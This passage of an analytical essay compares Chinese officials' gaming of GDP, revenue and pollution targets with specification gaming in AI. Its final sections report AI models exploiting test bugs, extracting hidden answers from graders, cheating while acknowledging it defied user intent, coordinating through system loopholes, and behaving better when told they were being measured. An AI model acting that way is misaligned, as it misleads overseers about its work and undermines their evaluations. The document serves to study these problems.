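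Poverty reduction also became a high-stakes target. The central government set 2020 as the deadline for ending extreme rural poverty. Yang (2025), in *Target Pressure and GDP Overreporting*, compared reported GDP with night-time light in poor counties and other counties. After the announcement, poor counties overstated their growth by about 23 per cent, so true growth of 5 per cent would be reported as 6.15 per cent. The overstatement grew as the deadline approached.

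Some of the 23 per cent could be real activity that gives off little light, as with other comparisons of GDP and night-time light. Anti-poverty money may have gone into farming, rural roads or housing, and this spending would also have increased towards 2020. The estimate comes from an unpublished conference paper, so it is best treated as a warning sign.

### Less weight for GDP

The rules for evaluating officials began to change long before the party told its personnel departments to stop judging cadres simply by GDP. Cai Zuo (2017), in *地方领导干部激励机制的运作与绩效* (roughly, "How incentives for local leading cadres work, and their effects"), analysed more than 600 sets of evaluation rules from 1991 to 2015. The first national rules for county leaders, in 1988, had only three indicators related to people's welfare. The 1995 rules had nine such indicators out of 24, and in the 2006 and 2009 rules welfare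 indicators outnumbered economic ones.

In the provincial rules for prefecture leaders, the average weights were as follows:

| Indicator | Average weight (per cent) | Range (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| All social indicators | 47.1 | 24–73 |
| of which environment | 13.9 | 4–40 |
| All economic indicators | 45.7 | 27–64 |
| of which GDP and its growth | 5.3 | 0–14 |
| of which government revenue and its growth | 4.5 | 0–14 |

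GDP's small weight understates its importance, because investment and tax revenue have weights of their own and tend to rise with it. Even so, these rules cover more than growth. Township leaders had a more traditional mix of goals, with economic goals still outweighing social ones.

The weights seem to have affected budgets. Using data from 2006 to 2013, Zuo compared the ratio of economic to social weights with what cities spent the following year. Where the ratio was 1.5 instead of 0.5, the share of the budget going to education, health and social security grew by about 1.8 percentage points less. Zuo takes this as evidence that officials learn from evaluation rules what their superiors want. But provincial leaders who care about welfare may give social targets more weight and also push for welfare spending in other ways, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

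In December 2013 the party's Organisation Department, which manages appointments, went further. In a notice on evaluation, it told superiors not to rank places by GDP or its growth rate and to give more weight to government debt. It also exempted some ecologically fragile areas from GDP assessment. In 2020, during the pandemic, the premier's annual work report contained no growth target. The five-year plan adopted in 2021 had no numerical GDP target either, for the first time in 35 years according to *The Post-Target Paradigm*, an analysis by the China research group MacroPolo. The group expected targets to be peripheral for at least the next five years.

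That expectation was wrong, at least for GDP. The government set an annual growth target again in 2021 and has continued to do so. In September 2024, when growth was below that year's target of around 5 per cent, the central bank cut interest rates and the Politburo called for efforts to meet the year's goals. The official growth figure for 2024 was 5.0 per cent. A mayor could reasonably conclude that growth still mattered to Beijing, despite the 2013 notice about rankings.

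### The 2026 campaign and the Nanning case

In late February 2026 the party began a campaign to teach its members a "correct view of governance performance". According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses consolidating, expanding campaign on correct view of governance performance* (2026), it targeted attitudes that lead to vanity projects, hidden risks, burdens on local communities and public discontent. The campaign had largely ended by 24 August, when a party meeting announced that the campaign had resolved the prominent problems. The article from Xinhua, the state news agency, contains no figures to support this.

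The campaign did produce some unusually detailed cases. As Wei (2026) reports in *Just how far are China's local officials going*, the party's anti-corruption watchdog and the group running the campaign announced three of them in late June. The largest concerned Nanning, the capital of the Guangxi region, which had inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan, or about 416 million US dollars. It did so with 15 plots of land that three state-owned companies had already received for free:

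1. The city assigned each plot a value, from 840,000 yuan up to 500 million.
2. The companies paid the city's finance department "land allocation fees" for the plots.
3. The finance department recorded the payments as government revenue.
4. It then returned the money to the companies as compensation for expropriated land.

Suppose a company pays 100 million yuan in this way and gets it back. Neither side is any richer, but the city records 100 million in new revenue. They can then repeat the process with the same money and the same plot. Nanning used one plot as many as 18 times, which at 100 million yuan a time would add 1.8 billion to the city's recorded revenue.

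Officials could do all of this without falsifying GDP. Revenue is a separate measure of their performance, and it carries nearly as much weight as GDP in Zuo's rules. It seems to have mattered more than GDP for county leaders' careers. Reducing the role of GDP does nothing to stop officials from inflating revenue, and may give them more reason to do so.

In another case, officials in Jiuquan, in Gansu province, described a landscaping project as flood and pollution control to obtain 55.95 million yuan from a central government bond programme. The third case, in Zhejiang, involved hidden debt. The party chose these cases as warnings, so they can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is, but they show that it continued more than a decade after the 2013 notice.

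At the end of the campaign, Xi Jinping called for better "differentiated assessment", which presumably means judging places by standards suited to their circumstances. This could help a poor county that cannot match a rich one. It also gives superiors more discretion, since someone has to choose each place's standards.

### Zhou's warning and his alternative

Zhou anticipated much of this in 2007. He accepted that adding environmental and other indicators would improve on GDP alone, but he expected three problems. Evaluators would make errors when putting numbers on things that are hard to measure. Officials would still neglect whatever wasn't measured. And as more indicators were added, the choice of weights would become more subjective, leaving officials less sure what to aim for and less motivated.

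His first two predictions have held up well. The air readings show that officials caused many of the errors deliberately, which makes them worse than he suggested. Mercury at provincial borders and factories just downstream of monitoring stations are examples of the neglect he expected.

The third prediction is harder to judge. Evaluation rules give superiors wide discretion. In the few provincial rules that gave a figure, results on targets made up between 0 and 72 per cent of a prefecture leader's annual assessment. Zuo found that failing a crucial target could block a promotion, but that success rarely guaranteed one. Manipulation of GDP figures has also declined, as one would expect if the incentive had weakened. Yet officials responded strongly to the water targets, which had precise numbers and serious penalties. An added indicator can evidently motivate officials when superiors give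 it priority, which they can't do for every indicator.

Zhou preferred to give residents a say in officials' careers, and proposed stronger supervision by local assemblies, elections with more candidates than seats, and more scrutiny by the press. Residents already know whether their local clinic is good, so superiors would not need to find an indicator of its quality.

Zhao Chen and Tong Xu (2011), in *走向“为和谐而竞争”* (roughly, "Towards 'competing for harmony'"), worked out when a contest over public satisfaction would beat one over GDP. In their model an official puts effort g into growth and s into services. Services also help growth, so residents' total benefit is

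gs + g + λs,

where λ is the value they place on services for their own sake. Of two officials, the one with the higher score wins promotion. Luck affects growth, and superiors can observe satisfaction only with some additional error.

Suppose λ = 1 and the prize is just large enough that officials in a GDP contest choose g = 2 and s = 1. Residents then get 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. If officials competed on satisfaction instead, and superiors could measure it perfectly, officials would choose 3 of each for the same prize, and residents would get 9 + 3 + 3 = 15. But if the error in measuring satisfaction is as large as the luck in growth, winning depends so much on chance that officials cut their effort to about 1.13 of each, and residents get only about 3.5. With these numbers, the satisfaction contest is better only if the error is less than about 78 per cent as large as the luck. That threshold is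 higher when people value services more.

The model's assumption that the error is random is optimistic. Chen and Xu mention that superiors sometimes penalise local leaders when residents take complaints to higher authorities, and that local governments respond by intercepting the petitioners. Local officials could distort a satisfaction survey in a similar way if they could influence who answered it or what people dared to say. Zhou's inclusion of the press and elections matters because both make complaints harder to suppress.

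China has tried only the mildest part of his proposal. In 2008 the Organisation Department commissioned the national statistics bureau to survey public satisfaction with the department's work. Some local evaluation rules also include opinion polls, but superiors still decide who is promoted.

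## How far the case resembles specification gaming in AI

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behaviour and reinforcing whatever scores well. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, occurs when an AI system satisfies its stated objective without achieving what the designer intended. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells an early example in which a boat in a racing game circled endlessly to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race.

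Newer systems do this in more elaborate ways. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defined cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model included code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

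The cheating also spoiled the measurement. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate (hours) | 95% range (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
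| Successes | over 270 | too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

Writers on AI seem to have mentioned China's GDP targets only in passing. A more common example is a Soviet factory that made tiny shoes because its superiors counted shoes, which appears in a reference entry on *Goodhart's Law* for AI alignment researchers. The comparison between the GDP targets and specification gaming therefore has to rest on a direct analysis of both.

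### The argument in four steps

A designer wants something hard to measure and rewards a proxy instead. A capable optimizer, meaning anything good at finding ways to raise a number, pursues the proxy, which then diverges from the goal.

| Step | Chinese officials | AI models on software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Good local government | Working software, written within the rules |
| Proxy | GDP growth | Scores on automated tests |
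| Optimizer | Leaders who control land, permits and borrowing | A model that can read and alter code |
| Divergence | Unneeded building, debt, false figures | Exploits that expose the tests or the answers |

The same mathematical model describes part of both cases. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model to AI. They prove that, under five assumptions, an optimized system puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation leaves out. Chinese officials did much the same when they reduced the targeted water pollutant at provincial borders but not mercury. The result covers this kind of neglect but not tampering with the measure itself, which both officials and AI models have also done.

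The Chinese evidence is weakest on whether superiors rewarded the proxy. The Diplomat (2024) describes GDP growth as often a "veto target", meaning that an official who missed it could lose credit for everything else. Yet most studies of provincial leaders find that growth did little for their careers, so officials may have responded to a belief about promotion that was only partly true. An AI model needs no such belief, because training changes it directly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that a model gets no reward for its score in an evaluation, so cheating there is a sign of what its training had reinforced.

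### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The simplest is **regressional**. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so anyone who picks the highest scores also picks large errors. Suppose ability and luck contribute equally to the differences in growth between cities. If a mayor's city grows 4 points faster than average in one year, ability accounts for only 2 of those points on average. If the city keeps up that lead for four years, and luck varies independently from year to year, the expected contribution of ability rises to 3.2 points. Li and Zhou found that average growth over a whole tenure predicted promotion better than a single year's growth, which suggests that superiors made some correction of this kind. Averaging cannot remove the advantage of a good location,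 such as a port, because that advantage lasts the whole tenure.

This mechanism must have operated in China, because no measure is free of error. It explains why superiors would promote some of the wrong people, but not why a mayor would build a housing estate that nobody needs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this mechanism as seemingly the easiest of the four to overcome.

In the **extremal** kind, a relation fails outside the range where people observed it. Zhou's point that GDP became a worse guide to residents' wishes as incomes rose fits this, and so do the diminishing returns to motorways. The fit is only partial, because Manheim and Garrabrant describe a proxy that reaches extreme values. Superiors judged officials on the growth rate, which was lower after 2010 than before. It was income, infrastructure and debt that had risen beyond their earlier range. Some of that would have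 happened in any country that grew rich, even without a contest among officials.

The **causal** kind occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. In the 2000s, productive companies probably raised both GDP and household spending, while a bridge that few people cross raises mainly GDP. This mechanism would produce the extra infrastructure spending that Chang and colleagues found in places short of their targets, and the weaker link between GDP and company revenue.

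In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, though, the person who intervenes is the one who wants the goal. The central government fits that description in 2008, when it wanted a real recovery but its stimulus left heavy industry with more capacity than it could use. A mayor who built a road expecting it to attract business also fits. A mayor who built the same road only to reach the target belongs under the fourth mechanism, but the GDP figures do not distinguish between the two cases.

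That fourth mechanism is **adversarial**: agents exploit the measure for ends of their own. One version is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the reward changes what the agent wants from

G to G + M,

where G is the agent's original goal and M the superior's measure. The agent then looks for causes of M that the superior had not considered. Nanning's officials found one when they passed the same money through the same plots of land to create revenue. Agents can also act before the selection takes place. If a patron sends a favourite to a place that is about to grow, a possibility that Zhou concedes, what looks like a good location is really patronage.

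Officials and recent AI models are most alike in the adversarial mechanism, in which they actively manipulate the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not consider this mechanism because the models in its experiments were too weak for it, but suggested that later models might be capable of it. Four years later, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden answers from METR's tests.

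### Did outcomes get worse?

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has proposed a "strong version" of Goodhart's law, in which results on the real goal first improve as a system gets better at optimizing a proxy, then stop improving, and finally get worse. He bases this on overfitting, in which a program trained on a fixed set of examples at first handles new cases better and later worse, because it has learned quirks of those examples. The pattern has exceptions even in machine learning, since very large models often overfit less.

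China fits the first half of this story well. The weaker correlation between GDP and prosperity after 2010 does not establish the second half, because a correlation can weaken without outcomes getting worse. For example, if three cities grow by 5, 7 and 9 per cent while household incomes rise by 4 per cent in all three, a city's growth no longer indicates how much its households gained, but households in every city are better off.

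*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimizing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Chang and colleagues' results for 2011–2019 fit the weak law, because extra growth seems to have brought companies and households little, but the figures show no sign that it made them poorer.

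Harm did occur, but not in the order Sohl-Dickstein describes. In data from 1993 to 2010, Jia found more water pollution under governors with a stronger incentive to pursue growth. That period includes years when GDP still tracked prosperity well, so the contest was damaging rivers while it was also helping to raise incomes. Debt is a better candidate for harm that came later. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2025) describes competition for growth as useful while officials encourage ordinary business activity, and as harmful once they replace it with borrowing. It is unknown whether that borrowing will leave residents worse off than they would have been without the contest, because nobody can observe how China would have developed without it.

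El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that whether the weak or strong law holds depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. This gives a reason to worry more about false figures than about wasteful building. A city has to find land, workers and money for each new bridge, which limits how far building can push GDP above its real value, but little except the risk of discovery stopped Nanning from repeating its circular land payments.

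### Differences between officials and AI systems

Officials understood what their superiors wanted. In this respect, current models resemble them more than early systems did, such as the boat in the racing game, which had no such understanding. The Chinese case is therefore a better guide to AI on this point than it would have been ten years ago. In METR's 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 model planned to copy the correct answer from the scoring program instead of computing it. When METR asked whether such a plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task it planned to cheat in 80 per cent of 20 runs, and the share was the same when it was asked not to cheat. People who were paid to take METR's tests also had a reason to cheat, but METR knew of only one who had done so in a similar way.

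The case is a less reliable guide to where the motive comes from. An official wanted a career before any superior mentioned GDP, whereas a model's tendencies come largely from training. Something like careerism may develop during training. Rogero reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found that o3 increasingly favoured what it took to be the grader's preferences over human instructions as training went on. But training can also produce proxy failures without any such motive, which the case of the officials would not lead anyone to expect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" style also favoured metaphors about creatures, without anyone noticing. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of one model.

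The case is a better guide to competition between AI developers than to the behaviour of a single model. Thousands of officials competed, and an honest one could lose to a rival who inflated the figures. Their superiors had little reason to look closely, since a province's results include those of its cities. AI companies similarly compete on test scores, and each benefits when its own model scores well. High scores can also overstate how useful a model is. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the two models at the top of the research group Epoch AI's capability index met the standard the group expects of its employees. Unlike a provincial governor, though, an AI company loses customers if its product only appears to work.

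The Chinese case is a worse guide to how easily a flawed measure can be fixed in AI, and probably too reassuring. The central government knew that GDP was a flawed proxy and had decades to revise it, and some of its repairs worked. *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* (Nian 2023) compared counties with and without survey teams that reported directly to the national statistics bureau. After a reform in 2009, the gap between reported growth and growth in night-time light fell significantly in counties with the teams. AI developers also know that their measures are flawed, but they have much less time to fix them. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause of the goblins. Rogero describes a more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI closed a loophole that its models had been using to coordinate inside its systems, and the models found another within days. AI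 systems are also quickly becoming better at optimizing, which officials did not. Beijing could always dismiss a mayor, but *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful, and that with a capable enough AI system the damage might be irreversible.

Successful repairs are also hard to recognise. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) reports that tests by the safety company Gray Swan in December 2026 found specification gaming in only 0.8 per cent of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That may be real progress. But *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, and in only 7 per cent when a line in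 the instructions mentioned that the environment measured behaviour. Peralice calls this result tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work on one environment. The Chinese case is a good guide here, because factories were similarly cleaner upstream of a monitoring station than downstream.

Officials who won promotion went on to set targets and judge the next round of candidates. If they had won by gaming the measure, they had little reason to question it. *The Limits of Meritocracy*, a study of the One Child Policy by Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, gives some reason to think such officials were promoted. But they might also have been good at spotting tricks they had used themselves, and nobody seems to have tested which effect was stronger.

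AI development has a similar but faster loop. Developers use models to grade other models and train new models on the output of old ones. OpenAI found many references to goblins in the material it had used to train GPT-5.5, a model that never had the "nerdy" setting. An official needed years to rise high enough to shape the next contest, but a model's habits can pass to its successor within months. The Chinese case therefore helps show how a bad measure can outlast the contest that first rewarded it, but not how quickly this can happen in AI.
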